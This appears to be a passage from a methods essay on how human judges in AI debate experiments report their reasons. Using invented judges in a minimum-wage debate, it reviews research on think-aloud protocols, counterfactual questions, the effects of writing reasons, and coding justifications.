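Nisbett and Wilson were mainly interested in the first two, but they admitted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A study by Wright and Rip, which MacCoun summarizes, shows how hard it can be to tell concealment from a sincere mistake. The researchers led some people to rely heavily on facts about colleges that others tended to ignore. They then hinted to half of the participants that some factors mattered more than others. People who had relied on the less respectable factors tended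 to report less accurately what had influenced them. Perhaps they were hiding what they had done, but some may have taken the hint as information about how sensible people choose and applied it to themselves.

Ellen, a second judge in the minimum-wage debate, is a Republican who noticed that Democrats wrote the bill. She would have ruled for debater B if the parties had been swapped. Unlike Dale, she thinks deciding a debate on party lines is embarrassing. She rules for A and writes only that A had better evidence on restaurant hours. Any of the three routes could have led to that sentence, and a coder would give it the same code each time, but what she would say under other conditions depends on the route.

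If the judge simply lacks access to what influenced her verdict, she remembers the line about the Democrats but not its effect. The line may have made her slightly less patient with B's figures without her thinking about it. She should be unsure if asked directly whether party mattered, and a promise of anonymity should not change her answer. Lack of access alone doesn't explain why she is so definite about restaurant hours, unless she is only reporting something she remembers thinking about.

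A plausible theory would explain her confidence. In that case, someone who had read the transcript and knew only that a fair-minded judge had ruled for A should be able to write much the same justification. Anonymity should again make little difference, but a change in her theory should matter. If she reads that judges of both parties tend to favour their own side, she may conclude that she did too. She would be right, but a judge who had not been influenced might say the same thing for the same reason.

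If the judge is concealing what drove her verdict, her answer should depend on her audience. She should be more willing to mention party on an anonymous form, or to a friend who shares her politics, than on a signed form for researchers. She should also be able to say what she thought when she saw the Democrats' names. Ericsson and Simon's theory implies that if she had that thought in words and did not censor it, it could appear in a think-aloud protocol, a recording of what she says while judging.

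Embarrassment can also affect sincere reports. Ellen might settle on restaurant hours as her reason because she prefers to see herself as someone who follows the evidence, and then believe it. An anonymous form would not reveal the party's influence, because she would not be knowingly hiding it. So if judges give the same reasons anonymously, that is evidence against deliberate concealment, but the wish to look fair may still have played a part.

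There is also some reason to expect that judges like Ellen don't notice their own partisanship. Nisbett and Wilson observed that people who knew about a bias such as the position effect would try to overcome it. If Ellen sincerely disapproves of partisan judging and notices herself doing it, she can reread B's speeches or change her verdict. So the party effects that remain among such judges should tend to be ones they haven't noticed. This argument doesn't apply to a judge who is happy to be partisan and only minds being caught.

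Nisbett and Wilson used a measure that could help assess judges' stated reasons. In one experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs, such as "ocean-moon", that made certain later answers more likely, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The pairs raised the average rate of these answers from 10 to 20 percent. For each answer, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number who had probably been influenced. They estimated the second number by comparing students who had learned the pair with students who had not. This "awareness ratio" ranged from 0 to 244 percent, so for some answers far more students reported an influence than had probably been influenced.

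The same calculation applies to the imaginary judges described earlier. Among judges whose own party backed A, party decided about 25 of the 80 verdicts for A. If 5 of those 80 judges name party as an influence on a signed form, the awareness ratio is 5/25, or 20 percent. If 15 name it in a matching group with the same verdicts but anonymous forms, the ratio is 60 percent, which suggests that some judges who signed their forms concealed a belief that party had influenced them. Even a ratio of 100 percent would not prove that judges know what influenced them, because the 25 who named party might not be the 25 whose verdicts it decided.

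## Thinking aloud while judging

If people can report what they are thinking more reliably than why they reached a verdict, researchers could record a judge's thoughts as they occur and use experiments to find out what drove the verdict. Researchers usually record thoughts with think-aloud protocols. None of the AI debate experiments described so far used them, so the evidence comes from studies of puzzles, reading, elections and a murder trial.

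### Running the procedure with a debate judge

The researcher begins with a neutral instruction that does not mention parties, evidence or reasons, such as "Say whatever goes through your mind while you read the debate and decide." According to *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes* (van den Broek, 2026), people tend to produce the kind of response they have just seen someone model, so a demonstration should not show someone complaining about politicians.

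The judge then practises thinking aloud on something harmless. In *Beyond retrofitting*, a study of a reading test, students warmed up on an anagram and a short passage. A debate judge could solve an anagram and then judge a brief debate on whether tea or coffee is better for a long drive.

During the real debate, the researcher says almost nothing. If the judge is silent for several seconds, the researcher says "keep talking", but never asks "why do you think that?" Asking that even once could lead the judge to spend the rest of the debate looking for reasons. *To grasp cognition in action, combine behavioral experiments with protocol analysis* (Reypens and Levine, 2017) says that participants should voice their thoughts without explaining them, which leaves the interpreting to the researcher.

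The debate should appear on the screen a short passage at a time, so that the researcher can match each remark to what the judge was reading. *How do people interpret information about colorectal cancer screening* asked readers to comment at each of 66 red dots in a leaflet. Van den Broek's group had people speak after every sentence. Frequent stops let people speak soon after they have a thought, but they also interrupt normal reading. One stop per paragraph might be a reasonable compromise for a debate, with the judge free to speak in between.

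Afterwards someone transcribes the whole recording, including pauses and false starts, divides it into segments of one sentence or idea, and labels each segment with the passage that was on the screen at the time. Van den Broek's group used only the first thought after each sentence in most analyses, because later thoughts may be reflections on the first. A debate researcher would probably want to keep the later thoughts too and mark which came first.

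### Speaking during the debate or just after it

Letting judges read silently and asking them immediately afterwards what they had been thinking would be easier than having them think aloud. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) compared the two methods in *The validity of verbal protocols*. They gave 24 students four tasks: adding three-digit numbers, solving anagrams, choosing between gambles and completing visual patterns. Each student used a different method for each task.

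When students had only their answer in front of them, they recalled much less than other students said while working. They averaged 4.6 statements per problem for the patterns, compared with 17.7, and 7.6 for addition, compared with 10.1. For the gambles, they left out about half of the early steps but none of the final ones. A judge who speaks only after the debate might similarly remember the conclusion but forget much of the reasoning that led to it.

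Students made more statements when they were shown the problem again. For addition, they averaged 13.3 statements, more than when people spoke as they added. Russo and colleagues suspected that students were partly reconstructing their steps from the numbers in front of them, not just remembering them, but could not be certain because they had no independent record of anyone's thoughts. The same could happen to a judge who rereads a debate to remember it.

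The timing of the best-known recordings of jurors matters because the jurors had already reached their verdicts when they spoke. Pennington and Hastie (1980), in *Representation and Inference in Juror Reasoning*, showed 60 people from a Boston jury pool a three-hour film of a re-enacted murder trial. Each person chose a verdict alone and then talked aloud about the case. Two of these jurors both said that the defendant was threatened in a bar, went home, took a knife and returned. One thought he had gone back for revenge and chose first-degree murder. The other chose self-defence, because he or she believed that the defendant had been frightened, that a friend had suggested going back for a drink, and that the knife was a bluff.

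Pennington and Hastie theorized that jurors build a story from the evidence and then look for the verdict that fits it best. These recordings are consistent with that, but also with jurors leaning towards a verdict early and arranging the story around it. The researchers acknowledged that they would need further experiments to show that the stories matched the jurors' actual thinking. Recording jurors' speech during the film would have helped show which came first, since a juror who voices a story of revenge an hour before mentioning guilt is unlikely to have invented it afterwards to fit a verdict.

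### Whether speaking changes the verdict

Thinking aloud is useful only if judges who do it decide much as they would in silence. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) pooled 94 studies with about 3,500 participants. The average correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, although people who thought aloud tended to take longer. But people asked to describe or explain their thinking, such as puzzle solvers who had to justify each move in the Tower of Hanoi, performed better than those who worked silently.

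Ericsson (2002), in *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity*, used the same distinction to explain why describing a face can make people worse at recognizing it. People in those experiments had to describe every feature in detail for five minutes, rather than just say what came to mind. The comments that Rahman and colleagues collected after each debate round fall between the two, because asking judges to interpret or criticize the argument may have made some of them more critical.

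An average near zero can also hide effects in opposite directions. Russo and colleagues found that thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on addition by 14. Ericsson and Simon's theory had implied that thinking aloud would not affect accuracy on the gambles but might affect it on the visual patterns, yet accuracy on the patterns hardly changed. Perhaps students took fewer shortcuts because they knew someone would hear them. Each figure comes from only six people, so the effects may be overstated, but the researchers' advice to check for them by including a silent group still seems right.

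Evidence from tasks closer to debate is mixed. *Reactive effects of concurrent verbalization in person perception tasks*, by Mumma, Draguns and Seibel, found that thinking aloud changed how people formed an impression of someone. *Tell Us What You Really Think* found that thinking aloud did not disrupt performance on verbal trick questions, where the obvious answer is often wrong.

### 640 people and a number game

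Think-aloud studies have usually been small because transcribing and coding speech takes so long. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated most of this work. They had 640 people think aloud online while playing the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, a player can multiply all four. Another 60 people played without being asked to speak.

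Software checked the sound level every 20 seconds and prompted quiet players to say more. Even so, the researchers discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings, about 19 percent, because they contained nothing relevant to the game. A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a map of the number combinations the player had tried. A program then checked the maps for mistakes, such as wrong sums, and sent faulty ones back for correction.

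To test the coding, two of the researchers mapped 50 recordings by hand. They measured agreement by how many changes it would take to turn one map into another. All seven language models tested agreed less with the two researchers than the researchers did with each other, though the best models came fairly close. Wurgaft and colleagues call the agreement moderate. Coding the 50 recordings by hand took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes, which implies more than 800 hours for the full set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, coded the full set in under two hours for $74.

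Players who thought aloud solved 49 percent of problems, against 53 percent for silent players on the same problems, a gap that could be due to chance. They also took longer, 125.1 seconds against 117.7. The discarded recordings may explain part of both differences. If people were most often silent on problems they solved at once, discarding those recordings would make the talkers look slower and less accurate. Speaking did not seem to change which problems were hard.

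### From transcripts to models of choice

*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether what people say while deciding adds anything to a record of their choices. The 72 participants thought aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. A language model then wrote small programs to imitate each person, and the researchers kept the program that best predicted ten choices the model had not seen. When the model had a person's speech as well as their choices, it found a better program for 43 of the 72 people than when it had only the choices, and predictions improved significantly on average.

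For 50 people, the best program also belonged to a different type. In many cases, it changed from one that directly compares the values of two gambles to one that first transforms and combines each gamble's payoffs and odds. This change is weaker evidence than the improved predictions, because a language model may find different programs if it runs the search twice on the same data. Xie and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

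A similar test would suit debate. If a judge's think-aloud transcripts from some debates help predict the same judge's verdicts in others, the speech contains information about what drives those verdicts. The test would need many debates per judge, though, and Rahman and colleagues' judges completed only about nine each. The researcher would also need to vary which party backed which side.

### What carries over from puzzles

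The recording methods and the finding that people slow down both carry over fairly easily to political debate. The coding is harder to transfer, because a program can check whether a player really got 12 from 3 and 4 but not whether "typical" was a complaint about a party or about a weak argument.

Missing remarks are also harder to interpret. Wurgaft and colleagues found that 47 percent of players who failed a problem that required division had never tried dividing, and concluded that most of these players had not considered it. That is plausible, since players have no reason to be embarrassed about dividing. But a judge who never mentions party may have considered it and been too embarrassed to say so.

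Reactivity needs a different test too, because a political verdict has no correct answer to score. The simplest substitute is to compare how often talking and silent judges rule for A, but this can miss a change in the party effect, D, which matters most. Of the earlier 200 judges, who worked in silence, 80 ruled for A when their own party backed it and 55 did when the other party backed it. Suppose that among 200 judges who think aloud, the counts are 72 and 62. The overall share for A is almost the same, 67.5 percent in silence and 67 percent aloud, but D has fallen from 0.25 to 0.10, perhaps because judges were more careful to be fair with someone listening.

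Even 400 judges would be too few to detect this reliably. The two values of D differ by 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.09, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A study would need nearly 1,200 judges to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, which would hardly have been practical before automatic transcription.

### Voters and readers of political arguments

The study closest to debate judging is probably the one in *Loud and Negative* (Rohrbach, 2022). Rohrbach and nine students recruited 72 German speakers through a Swiss university (the abstract says 78). Participants looked at mock newspaper front pages about fictional politicians for a minute each and guessed aloud what each person was like as a politician. Some pages were neutral, while others showed a candidate shouting at a debate, under attack for corruption or at a strip club. They later saw a man and a woman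 side by side and thought aloud about which one to recommend to a friend.

Coders divided the speech into sentences and marked each as positive, neutral or negative. Each additional negative thought in the first stage went with 37 percent lower odds that the participant would later recommend a male candidate. For female candidates, the published figures imply odds about 12 percent lower. Thoughts voiced early therefore predicted a later choice, but they may not have caused it, because an instant dislike could produce both the negative remarks and the choice.

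Participants rarely mentioned gender during the first stage, but when they had to choose, almost half mentioned bias against women or the shortage of women in politics. One man said that if he had to vote for somebody incompetent, it might as well be a woman. Rohrbach interprets such remarks as rationalizations, and *Gender on the mind?* (2025), another think-aloud study of voters, also found people using gender to justify a vote after the fact. But seeing a man and a woman side by side may have brought gender to mind, and a wish to elect more women could well have decided some close choices.

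To check whether speaking in front of an experimenter had affected the results, Rohrbach had another 142 people type their thoughts privately. Negative thoughts again counted against candidates, apparently less so for women, though the evidence for that gap was weaker. We can't tell from either version whether judges would mention their own party as readily. Supporting women in politics is a respectable reason for a debate verdict in many circles, unlike party loyalty.

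*Using “Think-Alouds” to Understand Variations in Political Thinking* (2010) is a smaller study, but it used actual arguments. Twelve students thought aloud while they used conflicting articles to form and defend a position on capital punishment. One of them, a strong conservative, found nothing to fault in an argument for the death penalty, and the researcher suggested that ideology might have blinded him. That may be right, but inexperience could also explain it, since he was new to political science and students at that level argued less effectively with their sources. The researcher, who openly opposed capital punishment, may also have found the flaws more obvious than a neutral reader would. A reader's failure to object is evidence of bias only if the same reader would have objected to an equally weak argument from the other side.

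### Dale thinks aloud

Suppose that Dale had thought aloud while he judged the minimum-wage debate. This invented transcript matches his remarks to the passages on his screen.

| Passage on the screen | What Dale says |
|---|---|
| The question, with a note that Democrats wrote the bill | "Fifteen dollars. That's a lot for round here. Democrats' bill, okay." |
| A says restaurants cut hours after the last increase | "Yeah, the diner did that. Makes sense." |
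| B cites a study in which workers' total pay still rose | "Who did the study, though?" |
| A says workers and employers should be free to settle a wage | "Right. That's between them." |
| B says that $12 an hour doesn't cover a typical rent | (Silent for 14 seconds. The researcher says "keep talking".) "Just reading. Rent's bad, yeah. That's fair, actually." |
| A sums up | "Okay, I'm going with A. The hours thing." |

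We learn two things here that Dale's written justification omits. He noticed B's point about rent and thought it fair. He also had both the restaurant hours and the freedom to settle a wage in mind before he announced a verdict, which makes it less likely that he picked them up afterwards as excuses. But his closing remark about "the hours thing" is already an explanation, and a coder should trust it no more than a written one.

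The transcript also suggests that he leaned towards A before either debater had spoken, because he already thought $15 was a lot. He then accepted A's claim because it fitted what he knew about a diner, but questioned the source of B's study. Taber and Lodge found in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* that people who read arguments for and against a policy tend to argue against the side they already oppose. So he may have questioned the study because he already leaned towards A, rather than the other way round. The leaning itself might come from his party or from what he knows about local wages.

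Dale wrote that he distrusts Democrats, but the only sign of this while he was thinking aloud was "Democrats' bill, okay". He may have thought of the complaint later, while looking for things to write. Or the distrust may have made him suspicious of B's study without his thinking it in words. During the 14 seconds of silence, he could have been reading, or he could have thought "typical Democrats" and kept it to himself because a researcher was in the room.

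One transcript can't settle this, but many could help if researchers combined them with an experiment, as Reypens and Levine recommend. The researchers would randomly vary which party backed each side and compare what judges said about the same passage. Suppose 40 of 100 judges questioned the source of B's study when the other party backed B, but only 22 of 100 did when their own party backed B. Party would then have affected how judges read the study, even if none of them mentioned party. To find out whether the extra suspicion also changed verdicts, researchers could rerun the debate without the study and see whether D shrank.

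## Written justifications and structured questions about reasons

Most researchers ask for reasons in writing after the judge has finished reading, instead of recording speech. They can give the judge an empty box for a written justification or use structured elicitation, which means fixed questions such as rankings, ratings and checklists. The same judge may answer differently depending on the format, and asking for reasons can itself change the verdict.

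### Five questions for Dale

Five common forms might look like this in the minimum-wage debate. Dale's answers are invented.

| Form | Wording | Dale's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open text | "Please explain your verdict in a few sentences." | His remarks about restaurant hours, freedom and the Democrats |
| Ordered list | "List your reasons, starting with the most important." | 1. Restaurants cut hours. 2. Wages are between worker and employer. 3. I don't trust the sponsors. |
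| Ratings | "How much did each of these influence your verdict, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very much)?" The items are the evidence on hours, the evidence on pay, the freedom to settle a wage, and which party wrote the bill. | 9, 3, 8, 4 |
| 100 points | "Divide 100 points among the same four influences." | 50, 5, 35, 10 |
| Counterfactual question | "Suppose the speeches had been the same, but Republicans had written the bill and Democrats had opposed it. Which side would you have ruled for, and how confident would you have been?" | "A, 70" |

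An open-text question lets Dale mention reasons the researcher didn't anticipate, such as the diner he knows. But most people write only two or three sentences, so if he doesn't mention party, he may have thought it unimportant or just felt he had written enough. The order of his sentences is also a poor guide to which reasons mattered most.

An ordered list fixes the last problem, but it doesn't show how much more the first reason mattered than the second. A judge who had only one reason may also add others to fill the empty lines.

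With ratings, every judge responds to the same items, so a researcher can compare hundreds of judges without coding any text. A judge who rates party at zero is denying that it mattered, which is more informative than not mentioning it. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen used rating questions in his experiments on party cues. The drawbacks are that the researcher chooses the items and that nobody knows what Dale's 4 means. He could mean that the item was enough to change his verdict, or he could be politely saying that it mattered a little. Some judges also rate everything highly.

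Dividing 100 points prevents that, but it assumes that influence can be divided into shares. Suppose Dale would have ruled for B if the figures on hours had been left out, or if the parties had been swapped. Each factor then accounts for the whole difference between A and B, and 50 points each would understate both. If either factor would have been enough without the other, neither was a driver, but Dale still has to allocate all 100 points. So his 10 points for party don't correspond to a tenth of D or of anything else a researcher could measure, though they may still be useful for comparing his answers across debates.

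Only the counterfactual question is directly about what drove Dale's verdict, and to answer it he has to guess how he would have reacted to a debate he never saw.

### Putting party on the list

Judges can admit to party loyalty more easily when it is on a checklist, because they only have to tick a box and its presence implies that other people have ticked it. But the checklist also lets them see what the researcher suspects. Ellen, who finds partisan judging embarrassing, might have written something vague about the bill's sponsors in an open-ended answer, yet firmly deny "loyalty to my party" when she sees it listed beside "the quality of the evidence". Other judges may tick the box only because the reason sounds plausible.

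Wording can reduce the suspicion. "Which party wrote the bill" names a fact about the debate, so choosing it seems less like a confession than choosing "loyalty to my party". The neutral wording also covers judges who used the sponsor as a clue to the bill's quality. A researcher who wants to distinguish these judges from those motivated by loyalty needs two items, such as "what the sponsors' record suggests about the bill" and "wanting my side to win", and should expect few people to choose the second.

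The open question should come first, on a page the judge cannot return to, because a judge who has seen the checklist may borrow from it. Suppose 6 of 100 judges mention party in the open text and 30 then rate it above zero on the checklist. The additional 24 may have held it back, forgotten it or picked it up from the list. It would help to include a decoy, an item that cannot have had any influence, such as "the debaters' tone of voice" in a debate the judges only read. If 12 judges rate the decoy above zero, many of the 24 may be people who rate every item above zero.

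Published scales rarely list identity as a possible influence, but one in *The Policy-People Gap* does. In that set of studies, people chose between applicants and also between general policies for selecting them. In the college admissions study, participants looked back at their two decisions and rated, from −5 to 5, in which one they had focused more on each of five factors: the applicants' objective achievements, the participant's own and the institution's values, the adversity applicants had faced, how easy the choice would be to justify, and "how your choice reflected your identity".

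That wording is less off-putting than "party loyalty", since many people are happy for a choice to reflect who they are. It is also broader, because identity here could mean being a teacher or a parent. The scale only compares two decisions, so a zero could mean that someone thought about identity constantly in both or never in either. A debate researcher could keep the item and change the scale to run from "not at all" to "very much". The item on justification is also worth borrowing, since some judges may pick the side they can most easily defend.

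### "Did this change your mind?"

Asking Dale, "Did learning that Democrats wrote the bill make you more or less likely to rule for A?" can produce a very misleading answer. Pollsters often ask questions like this. In 2017, a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against underage women made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, the Republican Senate candidate. Twenty-nine percent said more likely. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that these voters mostly meant that they supported him anyway. When people are asked how much their view has changed, they often report what their view is, which is called response substitution.

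Graham and Coppock tested this with Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota who was little known outside his district. A Democratic colleague had accused him of sexual harassment. One group of participants read about his record and the accusation, then said whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him. Among Democrats, 87 percent said it made them less likely to, while 57 percent of Republicans said it made no difference.

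For a second group, the researchers chose at random who would read about the accusation, and everyone rated their support for Cornish on a seven-point scale. Comparing those who read about it with those who didn't gives an estimate of its real effect. The accusation lowered Republicans' support by 2.01 points and changed Democrats' by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. So although nearly all Democrats had reported a change, their support hadn't changed on average, perhaps because they had little to lose.

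The second group then answered a counterfactual question. Those who had read about the accusation rated him as if they didn't know about it, and the others read about it and rated him again. Democrats' answers implied a loss of 0.49 points and Republicans' a loss of 1.07. This question worked much better than the change question because it correctly showed a larger effect among Republicans, but Republicans still reported only about half of that effect.

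Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the change question pointed in the opposite direction to the experiment in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the counterfactual question did so in 3. In two of those three, neither method found a clear effect. According to the paper's *Errata*, the exception was Cornish among Democrats, who reported a loss of support that the experiment did not find. Some real effects were so small that their direction in the experiment was partly due to chance, but this put both kinds of question at a disadvantage. On a stricter test, which compares the size of the effects, the counterfactual answers differed significantly from the experiment in 6 of the 20 comparisons.

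Debate studies already include part of the remedy, because judges give a verdict and a confidence rating first and so have less need to use the next question to express them. When Graham and Coppock let people state their current view before asking whether it had changed, the share who claimed any change fell by about 10 percentage points. For example, 70 percent of Republicans said that a list of provisions in the 2017 tax law had made them more supportive of it, but only 30 percent did if they had first said how much they supported it. The experiment found that the list had little effect in either party. Some bias remained when people stated their view first, and the counterfactual question left less.

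The researchers call the answers beliefs about causes rather than measurements of them. In debate, an experimenter can check those beliefs without knowing what drove any individual judge's verdict. Of the 100 imaginary judges whose own party backed A, 80 ruled for A. Suppose the experimenter asks all 100 to imagine the parties swapped, and 74 say they would still have ruled for A. Of the 100 other judges who actually saw the swapped version, only 55 ruled for A. The first group therefore put the effect of party at 0.06 (0.80 − 0.74), when it was 0.25 (0.80 − 0.55).

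Individual answers need more careful interpretation. If Dale had ruled for A with a confidence of 52, he might say "B, probably" to almost any change a researcher suggested, because he barely favored A. Also asking him to imagine a trivial change, such as different names for the debaters, would show whether he was responding to the parties or just expressing doubt. People may also find it harder to be honest about party than about the facts Graham and Coppock used, so the success rate in their study probably overstates what debate judges could manage.

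### When giving reasons changes the decision

All five questions assume that the judge has already reached a verdict. A judge who has to give reasons first may reach a different one. Lawyers say "it won't write" of a decision that seemed right until the judge tried to write down the reasons for it.

In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) found that Chinese judges were less affected by an irrelevant and prejudicial fact if they wrote their reasons before deciding. In the dissertation version, 145 serving judges read about a woman who chased three robbers in her car and hit their motorcycle, fatally injuring one of them. They had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or was guilty of manslaughter. Some also read that she was an official, that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day, and that another court would deal with the bribery.

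Among judges who decided straight away, those who knew about the bribe gave sentences averaging 1.30 years longer than those who did not (2.04 years against 0.74). Among judges who wrote reasons first, the gap was 0.34 years (0.96 against 0.62). A compulsory one-minute pause reduced the gap about as much, so the benefit may come more from stopping to think than from writing. In a theft case, by contrast, a previous conviction, which Chinese law says should count, added about a year to the sentence whether or not judges wrote reasons first.

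The evidence is weaker than those averages suggest. The reduction in the gap was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the differences in conviction rates, which are closer to a debate verdict than sentences are, could all be due to chance. Still, the result is some evidence that asking for reasons first would lower D, since many judges think they should ignore party labels too. A lower D may be welcome if overseers will require every judge to write reasons first, because the change is then part of the procedure. But if researchers ask for reasons only in a study, the judges they study will be more careful than the ones whose verdicts train the debaters.

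Liu also found that judges who delegated the writing of their reasons, as some judges do to clerks, became more biased. An overseer might therefore hesitate to let an AI assistant draft the judges' justifications.

Giving reasons can also make judgments worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters (a correlation of 0.11) than students who wrote about something else (0.55), according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons draws attention to features that are easy to put into words, and that people then base their preferences on those features.

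The article criticises the popular lesson that thinking is bad for you. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may not have remembered each jam clearly. Five people in an early version of the study wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam, and they agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are far too few to support a conclusion.

The paper also reports that the students' reasons agreed very closely with their own ratings. A coder would have concluded that the reasons explained the ratings. That might have been right, because writing down "too runny" may have caused the low rating that followed, but runniness might have made no difference if the students hadn't been asked for reasons. Because of this reactivity, a stated reason can explain the verdict the researcher collects and still be useless for inferring the verdict the judge would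 otherwise have given. The agreement may also have come from students trying to look consistent.

In a second experiment by Wilson and Schooler, 243 students chose college courses, some of them after rating every attribute of every course. Those who did the ratings also agreed less with expert opinion, and the researchers concluded that rating many attributes can make the alternatives look more alike. A judge who has to rate ten features of each debater's case before ruling may likewise favor either side less strongly.

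Which of these findings applies to a political debate may depend on what the judge is deciding. Liu argues that the problem found in the jam study does not apply to legal judging, because legal judging is analytical. Weighing studies of restaurant hours is also analytical, but deciding how much freedom matters compared with income may be more like deciding what one likes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) point out that a change of attitude is not necessarily harmful, since the new attitude may be better informed. The jam study could compare participants' ratings with those of experts. A researcher studying a minimum wage debate has no such standard, and so could show that writing reasons changed the verdicts but not whether it improved them.

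In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) report four experiments designed to test how giving reasons affects willingness to depart from a legal rule when it conflicts with a fair outcome. They note that people expect written reasons to make judges follow legal norms more closely. A debate judge may similarly find it easier to write "A cited a study" than to explain why a well-supported policy still seems unjust, and could lean towards the side with more citations.

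### Before or after the verdict

The timing effect can be large. In another of Liu's experiments, judges ruled on a case about a poor person who had caused harm. Of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons before deciding, 24 ordered full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 who decided first. The judges who wrote first were also less confident, at 56 percent compared with 69 percent.

Asking judges for their reasons afterwards avoids influencing the verdict only if they did not expect the question. Rahman and colleagues' judges had to explain every verdict, so from their second session onwards they presumably read with that in mind. A researcher could avoid this by asking for reasons only after a judge's last debate, but would collect far fewer of them. An easier check, as with thinking aloud, is to compare D with that of a random group who never give reasons.

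Judges who give their reasons after the verdict have more opportunity to adapt them to it. *The Policy-People Gap* reports a hint of this. People favoured the higher-scoring, richer applicant more often when choosing between two individuals than when setting a policy. The researchers asked how much people were motivated by fairness to individuals and by fairness across society. These concerns helped explain the difference between the two kinds of decision only when people answered after choosing. People may have adjusted their motives to fit what they had done, or may have discovered their motives by choosing. The published figures suggest that the difference between answering before and after could also be due to chance.

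One compromise is to ask for reasons on both sides before the verdict and for an explanation after it. Zenker (2018) tested the first step by instructing Swedish judges to give reasons for and against before stating their assessment. In the minimum-wage debate, the wording might be "Write the best reason for each side, then give your verdict." Dale would then have to write down B's point about rent, which his justification left out. Researchers could go further and have judges commit to their criteria before learning which party backs which side.

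### Who will read the reasons

Judges who learn before deciding that someone will examine their reasons can still reconsider, while those who learn afterwards already have a verdict to defend. Defending a position can strengthen it, even when an experimenter has secretly switched it. Some of the apparent effect of giving reasons may therefore come from expecting an audience. Liu cites a study by Lerner and colleagues in which having to articulate reasons reduced the influence of irrelevant emotions, which Lerner and colleagues attributed to a stronger sense of accountability.

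Liu's own test of publicity found no effect. Of 25 judges who were told that others would see their decisions and reasons, 16 ordered an insurer to pay in full, compared with 18 of 29 who were not told this. With so few judges, the test could have detected only a very large effect. The judges who were told about the audience were also promised anonymity, so they had little to fear from it.

Publicity may affect what judges write more than what they decide, especially where rules or manners limit which reasons are acceptable. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most have said in surveys that precedent plays at most a marginal role. Yet Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that precedent seemed to influence Chinese judges' decisions significantly. The judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes but rarely mentioned those cases. Liu and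 Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges under an improper influence can use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. A debate judge has no statutes to cite, but could justify a biased verdict with the many respectable arguments that two capable debaters will have supplied.

Anonymous forms remove some of the pressure on judges, provided they believe the forms are anonymous. Judges who write through a paid account on a research platform may reasonably suspect that the researcher could identify them. Collecting verdicts and reasons under a random code and telling judges plainly who will read them may help. Anonymity also makes it easier to write carelessly, so researchers should expect more one-line answers.

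Payment can undo the benefit of anonymity. Suppose researchers offer more paid work to judges who explain themselves well, as Rahman and colleagues partly did. If Dale knows this, he has a reason to expand on the restaurant figures and drop the line about Democrats, even if no one will ever learn his name. Paying the same for any honest answer avoids this but gives judges no reason to try hard.

Researchers have no record of the true reasons for Dale's verdict, so they cannot pay him for explaining it accurately. But they can ask him how many of 100 Republicans would rule for A if the parties were swapped, and pay him more the closer his answer is to the actual number. This would reward him for thinking seriously about the influence of party, but it would also tempt him to answer from a theory about Republicans in general, which he might then apply to himself whether or not it fitted.

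## Turning reasons into codes: categories, rules and agreement

A researcher who wants to count how many debate judges' justifications mention evidence, and how many mention a party, needs someone to read each one and decide what it contains. Two readers will sometimes decide differently. A codebook, the written list of categories and rules that coders follow, should make such disagreements less common. Pew Research Center (2020) calls a coding scheme reliable when people working from the same instructions usually classify an answer the same way.

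### One reason at a time

Dale's justification contains a fact about restaurants, a principle about freedom and a complaint about Democrats. A coder who gave the whole text a single code would have to guess which of these mattered most to him. So coders should treat each reason as a separate unit.

A workable rule is to count any stretch of text as a reason if it would support the verdict on its own. Text that only backs up another reason is part of that reason. In Dale's last sentence, "who have never cared about towns like mine" explains why he distrusts the Democrats, so the whole sentence is one reason.

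Coders will still divide some texts differently, which makes it awkward to compare their codes reason by reason. The simplest solution is to code each reason and then record, for each text, whether each code appears at least once. This discards how often a judge makes a point, but repetition is a poor guide to how much the point influenced the verdict.

Researchers can avoid most of the work of splitting answers into separate reasons by asking for each reason on its own line. A German survey panel uses this format to ask its members why they take part, and von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) report in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* that each answer usually fits a single category.

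### Nine codes

Long lists of codes tend to go unused. The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, once gave its coders nearly 600 codes for what people liked and disliked about parties and candidates. According to ANES's *2008 Open Ended Coding Project*, coders in 1996 never used 42 percent of the codes for candidates, while the 30 most popular covered 60 percent of the answers. Nine codes should cover most of what a debate judge is likely to write:

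| Code | The judge's reason is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A fact or study from the debate | "Restaurants cut hours after the last increase." |
| Argument quality | How well a debater reasoned | "B took one city and assumed everywhere is the same." |
| Failure to answer | A point that a debater ignored or dodged | "A never said how anyone pays rent on $12." |
| Value | A principle that bears on the question | "Nobody who works full time should be poor." |
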